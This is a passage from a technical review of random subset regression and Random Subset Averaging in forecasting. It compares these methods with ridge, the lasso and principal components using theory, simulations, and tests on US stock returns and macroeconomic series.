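| ρ | OLS on both predictors | OLS on x₁ only | Average of the two one-predictor forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 1.010 | 0.505 |
| 0.9 | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.019 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| 0.999 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

When ρ = 0, averaging halves two large coefficients, which makes its forecasts worse than those from OLS. Averaging becomes more accurate than OLS once ρ exceeds about 0.89, whereas dropping x₂ helps only above 0.995.

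### What averaging does to the coefficients

Elliott and colleagues prove that in large samples, the averaged coefficients equal a matrix Λ times the full set of OLS coefficients:

β̄ = Λβ̂, where Λ is the average over subsets of (SΣS)⁻SΣ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the predictors, S is a diagonal matrix with ones for the predictors in the subset and zeros elsewhere, and the raised minus sign means a generalised inverse. For three standardised predictors and k = 1, the first row of Λ is one third of (1, ρ₁₂, ρ₁₃), so the averaged coefficient of x₁ is one third of its coefficient in a regression on x₁ alone.

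When predictors are uncorrelated, leaving one out doesn't change the others' coefficients. Each predictor is in a fraction k/K of the subsets, so averaging multiplies its OLS coefficient by k/K. *Randomization as Regularization* (2019) gives κ = (K − k)/k as the ridge penalty with the same effect.

With correlated predictors, the shrinkage is uneven. When every pair has the same correlation ρ, averaging multiplies the estimate along the sum of the predictors by

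(k/K) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

All contrasts, which are combinations whose weights add up to zero, share another multiplier. With eight predictors, the multipliers are:

| k | Every direction, ρ = 0 | Sum, ρ = 0.95 | Contrasts, ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.956 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.981 | 0.146 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.994 | 0.429 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The multipliers over all eight directions add up to k whatever the correlations, because each regression has k coefficients and the averaged forecast therefore has k effective degrees of freedom. Correlation changes only how they are divided among the directions. At k = 1 and ρ = 0.95, nearly the whole degree of freedom goes to the sum, which the data determine well, and almost none goes to the poorly determined contrasts.

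Averaging can move a coefficient away from zero. If the true coefficients in the running example were 2 and 0, the averages at ρ = 0.99 would be about 1 and 0.99. These give nearly the same forecasts as the true coefficients while the correlation lasts. If the correlation then fell to zero, their average error would be 2.0, against 1.0 for OLS. With the original coefficients of 1 and 1, the error from averaging would be 0.005 after the same change.

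### The error at different correlations

For k = 1, equal correlations and coefficients that are all σ/√n, Elliott and colleagues derive the estimation error in units of σ²/n:

(1 + (K − 1)ρ²)/K + (1 − ρ)² × ((K − 1)/K)² × (K + K(K − 1)ρ)

The first term is the variance of the forecast. The second is the signal lost to shrinkage, made up of the share lost and the variance of the predictable part of the outcome. OLS has an error of 8 at every correlation when K = 8, and the averaged forecast has these:

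| ρ | Variance of the predictable part | Share lost | Error, k = 1 | Error with the predictable part held at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 77% | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.25 | 22 | 43% | 9.65 | 3.63 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 19% | 7.23 | 1.88 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 4.8% | 3.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 61.2 | 0.2% | 1.03 | 0.93 |

The error rises before it falls because the predictable part grows with the correlation. Between ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.25, the share of the predictable part that the average loses nearly halves, but the predictable part itself almost triples, so the total loss rises. In the last column, smaller coefficients keep the predictable part at 8, and the error falls throughout as the correlation rises.

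An error of 9.65 means that k = 1 can do worse than OLS, but a larger subset fixes this. The next table compares the best subset size with the best ridge penalty at each correlation, again with coefficients of σ/√n:

| ρ | Best k | Error of random subset regression | Error of ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3.10 | 3.35 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.26 | 2.58 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
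| 0.95 | 1 | 1.03 | 1.14 |

Elliott and colleagues likewise find that, in this design, one-predictor averages beat ridge at any penalty once ρ exceeds 0.85. The advantage comes from the multipliers on the contrasts. At ρ = 0.95, averaging with k = 1 and ridge with a penalty of 0.35 both keep 95.6 per cent of the sum, but ridge keeps 12.5 per cent of every contrast, compared with 0.6 per cent for averaging.

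Equal coefficients make this a favourable test because the contrasts then contain no signal. If the true coefficients are instead independent draws with mean zero and a typical size of σ/√n, ridge with κ = 1 is the best linear method. Its average error at ρ = 0.95 is 1.22, compared with 1.27 for random subset regression at its best k. When the coefficients alternate in sign, the k = 1 average has an error of 1.3, which is about the same as ridge with κ = 0.5 and well above the 0.4 from using no predictors.

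### Why the average beats its members

Suppose all of the signal lies along one direction, and averaging multiplies the estimate in that direction by m. A single subset then loses a share 1 − m of the signal on average, while the averaged forecast loses (1 − m)². If the predictors are uncorrelated and each subset contains a tenth of them (k/K = 0.1), a single subset loses 90 per cent and the average loses 81 per cent. With 100 predictors whose pairwise correlations are all 0.9, a single subset of ten loses 1 per cent of a signal along the sum of all 100, and the average loses 0.01 per cent.

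Averaging also reduces the variance. In *The Implicit Regularization of Ordinary Least Squares Ensembles*, LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk (2019) calculate this variance for uncorrelated normal predictors by comparing the regressions in pairs. The error two regressions have in common depends on how many predictors they share. Two random subsets of ten out of 100 share one predictor on average. With n = 200, the variance of a single forecast is 0.053σ², but the part common to two forecasts is only about 0.005σ², and the rest averages out.

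The table below continues the earlier example, in which each random subset contains ten of the 100 predictors, the coefficients are equal, n = 200, and the noise and the predictable part each have a variance of 1. The figures for correlated predictors are approximate.

| Correlation among the 100 predictors | MSFE of one subset | MSFE of the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.82 |
| 50 pairs, 0.99 within each | 1.91 | 1.67 |
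| One common factor, all 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Averaging also creates an exception to the rule that a forecaster with independent predictors should use either all of them or none. A forecast from a single random subset of 59 predictors has an MSFE of 2.00, no better than ignoring the predictors, but averaging the forecasts from many such subsets lowers the MSFE to 1.42.

Subsets of ten do worse here mainly because they shrink too much. Each predictor is missing from nine regressions in ten, so averaging cuts its coefficient by 90 per cent. LeJeune and colleagues show that multiplying the averaged forecast by a constant can recover much of the lost accuracy. In this example, the best constant is about 5.2, which lowers the MSFE from 1.82 to 1.48. With one common factor, almost no correction would be needed. *When do Random Forests work?* (2025) reports a similar effect in random forests, where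 withholding a good predictor does less harm if correlated ones are available.

### A bound for any pattern of correlation

The formulas so far rely on simple correlation patterns. Boot and Nibbering derive an upper bound on the error for any covariance matrix. They let n grow while K stays fixed, and assume that the true coefficients decrease in proportion to 1/√n. Without this assumption, OLS would eventually be best, because its estimation error would vanish while the bias from shrinking the estimates would remain.

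If no variables stay in every regression, the estimation error is at most

σ²k/n + βᵀΣβ − (k/K) βᵀΣM⁻¹Σβ

where M = uΣ + (1 − u)D and u = (k − 1)/(K − 1). D keeps the diagonal of Σ and has zeros elsewhere. M is a mixture because a random subset that includes one predictor includes any other given predictor with a probability of only u. For standardised predictors, M is the correlation matrix with every correlation multiplied by u.

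When every pair of 100 predictors has a correlation of 0.9 and k = 10, u is 1/11 and the correlations in M are about 0.08. The eigenvalues of M range from 0.92 to 9.1, so its condition number is 9.9. The condition number is 91 for a single subset of ten predictors and 901 for the full correlation matrix.

This comparison makes averaging look better conditioned than it is, because no step of the algorithm inverts M. Boot and Nibbering derive M from a restricted problem in which all subsets share one set of underlying coefficients, whereas the actual regressions can adjust their coefficients to whichever predictors are missing. The averaged coefficients effectively invert the matrix obtained by dividing each eigenvalue of the full matrix by its multiplier in Λ, and the condition number of that matrix is about 83. A single subset already achieves most of the improvement over 901, and averaging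 mainly reduces the signal lost and the variance of the forecast.

The bound is also loose because it limits the error of a typical single subset, which the average can only improve on. For uncorrelated predictors, Boot and Nibbering derive the exact error of the average:

σ²k²/(nK) + B(1 − k/K)²

where B is the variance of the predictable part. The corresponding bound is σ²k/n + B(1 − k/K), which is exactly twice as large when k is half of K.

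They also study random projection regression, which replaces the predictors with k weighted sums of them, using random normal weights. Which method has the smaller bound on forecast error depends on the coefficients. When the predictors differ in variance, random projections do better if the signal is in the most variable predictors, and random subsets do better if it is in the less variable ones.

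### When to average, and how many draws to use

For uncorrelated predictors, the bound guarantees that random subset regression beats OLS if

nB / (σ²K) < 1

The left-hand side is the average squared true t (coefficient over standard error), and the threshold is the same as for dropping a single predictor. The exact formula gives a higher threshold, (K + k)/(K − k), so averaging beats OLS in more cases. With K = 100, the threshold is 1.22 for subsets of ten and 3.9 for subsets of 59. At k = 99 it is 199, so some subset size beats OLS unless the true t's are typically above 14.

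These thresholds are derived for n much larger than K. In the example with 100 uncorrelated predictors and 200 observations, the average squared true t is 2, which is above the threshold for subsets of ten, so OLS should forecast better. But the average forecast from these subsets has an MSFE of 1.82, compared with 2.01 for OLS, because the estimation error of OLS is about twice its large-sample value of σ²K/n.

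The theory also describes an average over all subsets. Boot and Nibbering prove that, with K predictors, coming close to this average takes at most on the order of K log K random draws. For 100 predictors, K log K is about 460, and they use 1,000 draws in their simulations.

Even fewer draws may be enough in practice. If the draws are independent, stopping at N adds an error equal to the difference between the error of a single subset and that of the full average, divided by N. In the example with subsets of 59, the difference is about 0.59, so stopping at 100 draws adds about 0.006 to the MSFE. The best subset size tends to be smaller with fewer draws, because large subsets have more variance to average out.

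### How close the average comes to ridge regression

LeJeune and colleagues proved the best-known equivalence result. They let n and K grow in proportion, assume uncorrelated normal predictors and normally distributed true coefficients, and average over an unlimited number of subsets. In this setting, random subset regression with the best subset size has the same error as ridge regression with the best penalty, and no linear method can do better. K can exceed n, as long as the subset size k stays below n. With 400 predictors, 200 observations and B = σ² = 1, the best subsets have about 88 predictors, and both methods have an estimation error of 0.78.

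LeJeune and colleagues leave the correlated case open and suspect that the equivalence fails there. They reason from dropout, a technique from neural networks in which a single set of coefficients has to fit the outcome while random predictors are missing. In linear regression, dropout gives

β̂ = (1/q)(XᵀX + ((1 − q)/q) diag(XᵀX))⁻¹ Xᵀy

where q is the probability of keeping a predictor. This contains the same kind of mixture of a matrix and its diagonal as M does. It differs from ridge if the predictors have unequal variances, although for standardised predictors it is still ridge up to a constant, however correlated they are.

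*Asymptotics of the Sketched Pseudoinverse* (LeJeune, Patil and colleagues, 2022) proves that random projections act like ridge regression in large problems, for general covariance matrices. With k projections and no other penalty, the equivalent ridge penalty is the one that gives ridge regression k effective degrees of freedom. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) obtains a similar result for averages over other random features. Neither theorem covers random subsets of correlated predictors.

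Still, we can compare the multipliers directly, because random subset regression also has k effective degrees of freedom:

| Design | Direction | Random subsets | Ridge with k degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 8, k = 1, all correlations 0.95 | Sum | 0.956 | 0.81 |
| | Contrasts | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| K = 100, k = 10, all correlations 0.9 | Sum | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| | Contrasts | 0.091 | 0.091 |
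| K = 100, k = 10, 50 pairs at 0.99 | Sum of a pair | 0.190 | 0.199 |
| | Difference of a pair | 0.010 | 0.001 |

With 100 predictors and one common factor, averaging over subsets of ten is nearly equivalent to ridge regression with κ = 1. Any large advantage over ridge in such data would have to come from how the forecaster chose k and κ. The two methods clearly differ in the small problem.

A different way of drawing subsets makes the equivalence exact, even in small samples. In *Ensemble Kernel Methods, Implicit Regularization and Determinantal Point Processes*, Schreurs, Fanuel and Suykens (2020) draw each subset with probability proportional to the determinant of its part of the matrix, after dividing every entry by a constant α. This determinant is close to zero when a subset has nearly redundant members, so such subsets are rarely drawn. They draw observations rather than predictors,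 but the identity holds for any positive definite matrix. Applied to XᵀX, it implies that the average of the subset regressions is exactly ridge regression with κ = α/n.

In the running example with κ = 0.025, this scheme would draw both predictors 95 per cent of the time at ρ = 0 and 28 per cent at ρ = 0.99. Uniform draws ignore the correlations, so the shrinkage comes from averaging alone.

### Random Subset Averaging

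Random subset regression gives every draw the same weight, even when some subsets clearly fit better than others. Random Subset Averaging (RSA) estimates the weights. Cui and Hu proposed it in December 2025 and revised it in July 2026 with Haitao Zheng. It works as follows:

1. Include each predictor in a subset independently with probability q, and draw L groups of M subsets in this way.
2. Fit an OLS regression to each subset.
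3. Within each group, combine the M forecasts with estimated weights.
4. Combine the L group forecasts with a second set of estimated weights.

In both rounds, the weights are non-negative, add up to one, and minimise the Mallows criterion:

(sum of squared errors in the sample) + 2σ² × (weighted average number of predictors)

The second term corrects for overfitting. When the weights are fixed, it makes the criterion an unbiased estimate, up to a constant, of the squared error against the noise-free outcome. In practice, σ² has to be estimated.

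Suppose that σ² = 1 and one regression has ten predictors and a sum of squared errors of 120, while another has five predictors and a sum of 130. Both have a criterion of 140. If the squared differences between their fitted values add up to 20, weighting the two regressions equally lowers the criterion to 135. Averaging therefore lowers the criterion when regressions have similar criterion values but different fitted values.

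Including each predictor independently makes the subset sizes vary. With K = 100 and q = 0.1, a subset has ten predictors on average, with a standard deviation of three. The error of a subset regression with little or no penalty peaks when its number of predictors is close to n. Ruben and Pehlevan (2023), in *Learning Curves for Noisy Heterogeneous Feature-Subsampled Ridge Ensembles*, point out that if the sizes differ, only some members of the average are near the peak, and they propose drawing the sizes from a distribution whose spread can be set separately. RSA's draws give less protection in large problems, since with 1,200 predictors and q = 0.1 most subsets have between 110 and 130 predictors. Choosing q by cross-validation, as Cui and Hu do, probably matters more for avoiding the peak.

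### What "asymptotically optimal" means for RSA

Cui and Hu prove that RSA is asymptotically optimal. As the sample grows, the squared error with the estimated second-round weights, divided by the squared error with the best possible second-round weights, tends to one. This compares RSA only with other weightings of the same group forecasts, so RSA can be optimal by this definition and still forecast poorly if the subsets are badly chosen.

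The theorem also requires the first-round weights to converge to fixed values, and the smallest achievable squared error, summed over the sample, to grow faster than both L² and LM². One version of RSA uses 30 groups of 30 subsets, so LM² is 27,000. With 100 uncorrelated predictors, 200 observations and B = σ² = 1, Cui and Hu's formula for a common inclusion probability gives a smallest total squared error of about 67, far below 27,000, so the theorem offers little reassurance at ordinary sample sizes.

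The conditions help explain why RSA has two rounds. Weighting all 900 regressions at once would require the total error to grow faster than (LM)², which is 810,000. But two rounds are less flexible than one. Any two-round weighting is also a possible one-round weighting, so the best one-round weights are at least as good, and RSA can do better only because its weights are easier to estimate.

To compare RSA with other methods, Cui and Hu assume that the predictors are orthogonal, which means exactly uncorrelated in the sample. They derive these smallest achievable total errors, where S = nΣβⱼ²:

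- random subset regression, or RSA with one common inclusion probability: Kσ²S / (S + Kσ²)
- RSA with a separate inclusion probability for each predictor: Σ nβⱼ²σ² / (nβⱼ² + σ²)

If σ² = 1 and each of eight predictors has nβⱼ² = 1, both formulas give 4. If one predictor has nβⱼ² = 8 and the other seven have no effect, the first formula still gives 4 but the second gives 0.89. Separate probabilities help because they shrink weak predictors more than strong ones. But the ideal probability for predictor j, nβⱼ²/(nβⱼ² + σ²), depends on the unknown coefficient. Cui and Hu leave the choice of separate probabilities to future work and use one common probability in all their simulations and applications. By their theorem, this version has no advantage over random subset regression when the predictors are orthogonal.

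That part of the theorem seems to overstate the error, because estimated weights can also be larger for subsets that contain strong predictors. Suppose there are two orthogonal predictors, and only the first has an effect, which is very large. The formula for a common probability gives a total error of nearly 2σ². But with enough draws, some subsets contain only the first predictor, and putting all the weight on them gives an error of σ². The formula appears to hold only if the weights don't depend on which predictors each subset contains, as is the case with equal weights. Weighting may therefore reduce RSA's error even with a common probability, although the weights must be estimated.

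Cui and Hu designed RSA for correlated predictors, but none of these risk formulas covers them. The optimality theorem allows correlation but doesn't compare RSA with random subset regression or ridge.

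## Tests on simulated and economic data

The theory of subset averaging mostly covers large samples or uncorrelated predictors. Simulations and forecasts of real data are needed to test whether the method works with correlated predictors in samples of ordinary size.

### Eight equally correlated predictors

Elliott and colleagues simulated the design behind their formula for one-predictor averages, with eight equally correlated predictors, coefficients of σ/√n and 100 observations. They drew 25,000 samples at each of five correlations and made one forecast from each sample. They measured accuracy by out-of-sample R², with the sample average of the outcome as the benchmark.

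In the table below, the R² values for OLS and random subsets come from the paper. The highest possible R² and the MSFEs were calculated here from the design, with σ² = 1.

| ρ | Highest possible R² | R², OLS | R², random subsets (best k) | MSFE, OLS | MSFE, random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | −1.2% | 3.5% (4) | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 0.25 | 18.8% | 11.7% | 16.1% (4) | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 27.2% | 19.6% | 24.6% (3) | 1.10 | 1.04 |
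| 0.75 | 34.0% | 27.9% | 32.8% (2) | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| 0.95 | 38.6% | 32.6% | 37.6% (1) | 1.10 | 1.02 |

The R² of both methods rises by about 34 percentage points between the first row and the last. For OLS, the whole rise comes from a more predictable outcome, since its MSFE stays the same apart from simulation noise. For random subsets, about 32 points come from the more predictable outcome and 2 from lower estimation error, which is the real benefit of correlation here. That benefit looks small because noise makes up most of the MSFE, but the estimation error falls by two thirds, from about 0.05 to 0.02.

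Ridge regression's best R² is never more than 0.3 percentage points below that of random subsets of the best size, while the lasso's is 0.8 to 2.1 points below. Equal coefficients favour averaging, so Elliott and colleagues also tried a design in which four of the eight predictors have no effect. At ρ = 0.95, random subsets and ridge both reach an R² of 12.5 per cent, and the lasso reaches 12.2. The lasso gains little advantage from this design because the effects of the useful predictors are too weak to stand out.

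All these scores use the subset size or penalty that turned out best, which a forecaster would not know in advance.

A further simulation tested whether random draws can replace the full set of subsets. With 15 predictors, averaging all 5,005 subsets of six gave an R² of 54.15 per cent, and averaging a random quarter of them gave 54.17. (The levels are rough. With 20 predictors the best score was 70.4 per cent, although even the true coefficients would be expected to give only 68.1 in that design.)

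### A hundred predictors with random correlations

Boot and Nibbering simulated 10,000 samples, each with 100 predictors, 200 observations and a new random correlation matrix. Two predictors in such a matrix typically have a correlation of only about 0.1, but the matrix's condition number is usually above 100,000. They gave 10, 50 or 100 of the predictors equal coefficients of 0.5, 1 or 2 times σ/√n. They measured prediction errors against the noise-free outcome and reported them relative to the error of the sample average.

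When all 100 coefficients equal σ/√n, the relative error is 0.423 for random subsets, 0.422 for random projections, 0.423 for ridge, 0.539 for the lasso and 0.663 for principal components regression. Across all nine settings, the errors of random subsets and ridge differ by at most 0.003. This is strong evidence that the two methods are nearly interchangeable in a problem of this size, at least when each is tuned optimally.

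A second set of simulations separates them. Boot and Nibbering replaced the predictors with their principal components and let ten of these affect the outcome, either the ten with the largest variances or ten from the middle of the ranking. The relative errors include these:

| Method | Signal in the top ten, coefficients of σ/√n | Signal in the middle ten, coefficients of 2σ/√n |
|---|---|---|
| Random subsets | 0.842 | 0.923 |
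| Random projections | 0.428 | 1.001 |
| Ridge | 0.429 | 1.000 |
| Principal components | 0.300 | 1.060 |
| Lasso | 0.485 | 1.000 |

Random subsets do worst when the signal is in the most variable components, but they are the only method that beats the sample average when the signal is in components with intermediate variance.

The methods appear to have worked on the components themselves, which are uncorrelated and differ only in variance. Averaging over random subsets then shrinks every coefficient by the same factor, whereas ridge and random projections shrink those of the less variable components more. The best subset sizes are consistent with this. In the first column, the best size is 28, close to what the formula for uncorrelated predictors implies. The results therefore probably don't show that random subsets can find a signal in the weak directions of correlated data.

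With subsets of the original predictors, the advantage in the middle components should mostly disappear, and the poor result for the top components should disappear too, because correlation makes averaging favour the strong directions much as ridge does. The second set therefore tests the effect of drawing subsets from principal components, but provides little evidence about drawing them from correlated predictors.

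### Random Subset Averaging at two correlations

Cui and Hu, with Haitao Zheng, compared RSA with other methods in the July 2026 version of their paper, using correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 between neighbouring predictors. Their largest design has 1,200 predictors and 800 observations. Only 360 predictors, at random positions, affect the outcome, and their coefficients are positive and decline slowly.

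The first two columns of numbers below show errors against the noise-free outcome. The last two show the same errors divided by the variance of the predictable part of the outcome, which is about 6.4 for ρ = 0.1 and 24 for ρ = 0.9.

| Method | Error at 0.1 | Error at 0.9 | Relative error at 0.1 | Relative error at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.15 | 2.50 | 50% | 10% |
| Random subset regression | 5.27 | 3.20 | 83% | 13% |
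| Lasso | 3.80 | 4.51 | 60% | 19% |
| Random forest | 5.05 | 14.95 | 79% | 61% |

Cui and Hu conclude from the raw errors that methods without random subsets perform much worse as correlation rises. But the lasso's relative error falls by a factor of three over the same range. The relative errors support the weaker claim that RSA and random subset regression gain more from correlation than the lasso does.

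The relative errors are comparable only if the noise grew in proportion to the signal. In another set of simulations, Cui and Hu fix the predictable share of the outcome's variance at 0.7, and the results fit the same rule. In a design with 80 predictors, 800 observations and faster-declining coefficients, the rule implies average OLS errors of 0.06 at the lower correlation and 0.68 at the higher one. Mallows model averaging, which should be close to OLS with so many observations, has the same average errors.

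The same rule explains an apparent exception. With 80 predictors and slowly declining coefficients, RSA's error rises from 0.42 to 0.78 as the correlation goes from 0.1 to 0.9. But the variance of the predictable part rises tenfold, so the error relative to that variance falls from about 8 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

### Is the comparison with random subset regression fair?

Random subset regression becomes OLS when the subset size k equals the number of predictors K, so with a sensible choice of k it should not do much worse than OLS. In the 80-predictor design with faster-declining coefficients and ρ = 0.1, its error is 1.03, about 16 times that of OLS. Averaging over subsets of about nine predictors would give that error, so the subsets were probably far too small.

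This also accounts for much of RSA's lead in the largest design. At ρ = 0.1, the predictors are nearly uncorrelated, and the results of LeJeune and colleagues for uncorrelated predictors imply that random subset regression could reach an error of about 3.9 with subsets of around 470. That would close nearly two thirds of the gap between 5.27 and RSA's 3.15. The rest may come from RSA's estimated weights, since this design has many useless predictors to avoid. There is no equally simple calculation for ρ = 0.9.

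The benchmarks include neither ridge nor plain OLS. Omitting ridge is more serious because it nearly tied with random subsets in both of the other simulation studies. Without it, the results can't establish that RSA handles correlated predictors better than ordinary shrinkage does.

### Where RSA does worse

When all the predictors matter and ρ = 0.9, random subset regression beats RSA in all six designs with 100 observations. With 150 predictors and slowly declining coefficients, for example, its error is 5.70 and RSA's is 6.79. With 300 observations, RSA does at least as well in all six designs.

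Cui and Hu attribute the small-sample result to RSA's varying subset sizes, since an occasional large subset makes the regression very noisy. Tuning may matter as much. In one of these designs, with 125 predictors and faster-declining coefficients, RSA has an error of 1.98 when cross-validation chooses the inclusion probability q and 1.50 when q is fixed at 0.1. Random subset regression has an error of 1.21. RSA also estimates two rounds of weights from the same 100 observations.

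Random correlation matrices produce a similar pattern. RSA has a lower error than random subset regression in 20 of 24 designs, but a much higher error in one. In that design, with 1,200 predictors and 800 observations, RSA's error is 1.13, compared with 0.79 for random subset regression and 0.75 for RSA with q fixed at 0.1. A poor choice of q is evidently possible even with a large sample.

Cui and Hu also give two sets of results for the design with 100 observations and 66 predictors, under the same description. At ρ = 0.9 with slowly declining coefficients, the errors are:

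| Method | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 11.73 | 3.94 |
| Random subset regression | 6.58 | 5.53 |
| Mallows model averaging | 65.09 | 18.99 |

Random subset regression performs best in the first set and RSA in the second, so their ranking in small samples does not seem reliable. Mallows model averaging does much worse than forecasting the mean in the first set and much better in the second. RSA's error relative to the predictable variance falls as the correlation rises in both sets, so that finding seems fairly reliable.

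The second round of weighting seems to help. In the largest design at ρ = 0.9, RSA has an error of 2.50 with two rounds and 2.82 with one, and two rounds do at least as well in nearly every other design. If the single-round version used only as many regressions as one of RSA's groups contains, part of the advantage may come from combining more regressions.

### Forecasts of US stock returns

Elliott and colleagues forecast the quarterly return on the S&P 500 share index minus the Treasury bill rate. They used 12 predictors, including valuation ratios, interest rates and inflation. Two of them, the dividend-price ratio and the dividend yield, differ only in whether they use the current or the previous value of the index. They left out two other variables that were exact linear combinations of others. They refitted the regressions every quarter on all the data since 1947 and made 184 forecasts,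 for 1965 to 2010.

With a benchmark of the average past return, the out-of-sample R² depends heavily on subset size:

| Predictors per regression | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 4.1% |
| 3 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 3.0% |
| 6 | 0.1% |
| 8 | −3.7% |
| 12 (OLS) | −16.9% |

The number of predictors in each regression affects forecast accuracy much more than the number of regressions averaged. There are 66 possible pairs of predictors and 66 possible sets of ten, but averaging the regressions on sets of ten gives an R² of −9.0 per cent. Averaging fewer than 100 randomly chosen regressions of mixed sizes gives about the same accuracy as averaging all 4,096.

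Estimated weights add almost nothing in these data. When Elliott and colleagues weighted the regressions by how well each one fitted, the R² for pairs rose from 4.10 to 4.14 per cent. Stock returns are so noisy that regressions of the same size fit about equally well, so there is little basis for weighting one more than another.

The best ridge regression had an R² of 2.8 per cent. It used the largest penalty tested, and R² was still rising with the penalty, so a larger penalty might have given a higher R².

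A stricter test, covering 1970 to 2010, used only past forecasts to choose each method's setting. The R² was 1.5 per cent for random subsets, 0.7 per cent for ridge and 0.3 per cent for bagging. The lasso, the elastic net and Bayesian model averaging (which weights regressions by their estimated probability of being true) predicted returns less accurately than the average past return did. The random subsets contained two or three predictors throughout, and almost always two after 1990.

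An R² of 1.5 per cent may still be useful to an investor. The researchers calculated that someone who used these forecasts to divide money between shares and Treasury bills would have gained the equivalent of 1.3 percentage points a year over someone who used the average past return. The gain with ridge regression was 1.1 points.

Random subsets, ridge and bagging each forecast better than the average past return, but with p-values of about 0.075, none of the improvements is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Elliott and colleagues did not test the difference between random subsets and ridge, and a gap of 0.8 points over 164 quarterly forecasts could easily be chance.

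### Forecasts of 130 macroeconomic series

Boot and Nibbering ran a much larger test on macroeconomic data, where the predictors are strongly correlated. They forecast each of 130 monthly US series one month ahead, from January 1980 to December 2014. Every regression included the last four values of the series being forecast, and the methods drew on 131 further predictors, mainly the other 129 series. They chose subset sizes and penalties from past forecasting performance, so the results do not depend on hindsight.

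The first column below gives the share of series for which random subset regression had a lower MSFE than the method named. The second gives each method's average MSFE relative to a regression on the four past values alone.

| Method | Random subsets more accurate | Average relative MSFE |
|---|---|---|
| Random subsets | – | 0.923 |
| Random projections | 57% | 0.929 |
| Ridge | 67% | 0.930 |
| Lasso | 71% | 0.935 |
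| Principal components | 89% | 0.959 |
| Partial least squares | 82% | 0.965 |

Partial least squares builds its components from the predictors' relations with the outcome. Random subset regression was the most accurate of the methods for 40 per cent of the series. The paper's main figure, at least 66 per cent, comes from comparing it with one standard method at a time.

The advantage over ridge is small. Ridge was less accurate for two thirds of the series, but the average MSFE differs by less than 1 per cent. The 130 series also move together, so they provide far fewer than 130 independent comparisons. The advantage over principal components is larger and more convincing. Principal components were more accurate for about a tenth of the series, and none of those differences was statistically significant.

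The best method varied by series. Random subsets had the lowest relative MSFE for industrial production (0.820, against 0.844 for ridge) and for unemployment. Random projections did best for inflation and the three-month interest rate.

The best subsets were larger than for stock returns, which makes sense with ten times as many predictors and more predictable outcomes. Boot and Nibbering recommend at least 20 predictors. Across all 130 series, though, the exact number hardly matters over a wide range:

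| Predictors per regression | Average relative MSFE |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.984 |
| 5 | 0.948 |
| 15 | 0.925 |
| 30 | 0.929 |
| 50 | 0.966 |
| 100 | 1.245 |

Forecasts of industrial production were most accurate with more than 30 predictors in each subset when averaging over subsets, but with only about six components when using principal components regression. The two numbers measure different things because a regression on six components uses one degree of freedom on each of the six strongest directions, while an average over subsets of 30 predictors spreads 30 degrees of freedom over all directions, with more going to the strong ones.

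### Collinearity within the subsets

Boot and Nibbering report that some random subsets were so collinear that the computer could not invert the matrix accurately, and they dropped these from the average. Large subsets are the most likely to fail this way. If three of the 131 predictors were almost exactly related, all three would appear in about 1 per cent of subsets of 30 but in 44 per cent of subsets of 100. The published accuracy therefore excludes the most collinear subsets, although numerical failures were probably rare at the subset sizes that forecast best.

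To test whether more redundancy would help, they also added five more lags of every series. This raised the number of regressors to 781, while the first estimation sample had only 174 observations. The relative MSFE of random subsets got worse for all four series they examined, rising from 0.820 to 0.878 for industrial production and from 0.906 to 0.978 for the three-month interest rate. Past values of a series may be strongly correlated with its current value, but a subset that includes an old value instead of the current one loses recent information. For industrial production, the relative MSFE of principal components improved from 0.890 to 0.849, making it the best method for that series.

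An older data set of 132 series gave similar results for forecasts from 1973 to 2003. Random subsets again did best for industrial production and unemployment, with relative MSFEs of 0.804 and 0.809, compared with 0.837 and 0.824 for ridge. The two methods tied on inflation. The two data sets cover overlapping years and many of the same variables, so this is only a partial replication.

### Daily returns on the S&P 500

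Cui and Hu tested RSA on daily S&P 500 returns, using a data set built from the prices of 332 US stocks. They fitted each model to 252 trading days and forecast up to 22 days ahead. They left out the financial crisis and analysed 2004 to 2007 and 2010 to 2016 separately.

For each forecast horizon, a selection procedure kept the best method and any others that were not significantly worse. It kept RSA at 15 of the 22 horizons in the first period and 17 in the second. These counts overstate the evidence, because forecasts for neighbouring horizons use the same data and largely share their errors. RSA's accuracy also varied less than that of most competitors.

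The original predictors were strongly correlated, but Cui and Hu transformed them into uncorrelated ones before applying any method. This would not change OLS forecasts that use all the predictors, but it does affect methods based on random subsets, because uncorrelated predictors can't substitute for one another. Cross-validation therefore chose fairly high inclusion probabilities, as it had in the simulations with low correlation. Because of the transformation, the test does not show how well RSA forecasts from correlated financial data.

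The test on stock returns also lacks the most important benchmark, the average past return. It compared RSA with the lasso and two similar selection methods, random subset regression, random forests and other forms of model averaging. Because daily returns are close to unpredictable, the method that shrinks its forecasts most tends to forecast best. A comparison with the average past return would show whether RSA predicted anything or only added less noise than these methods did.
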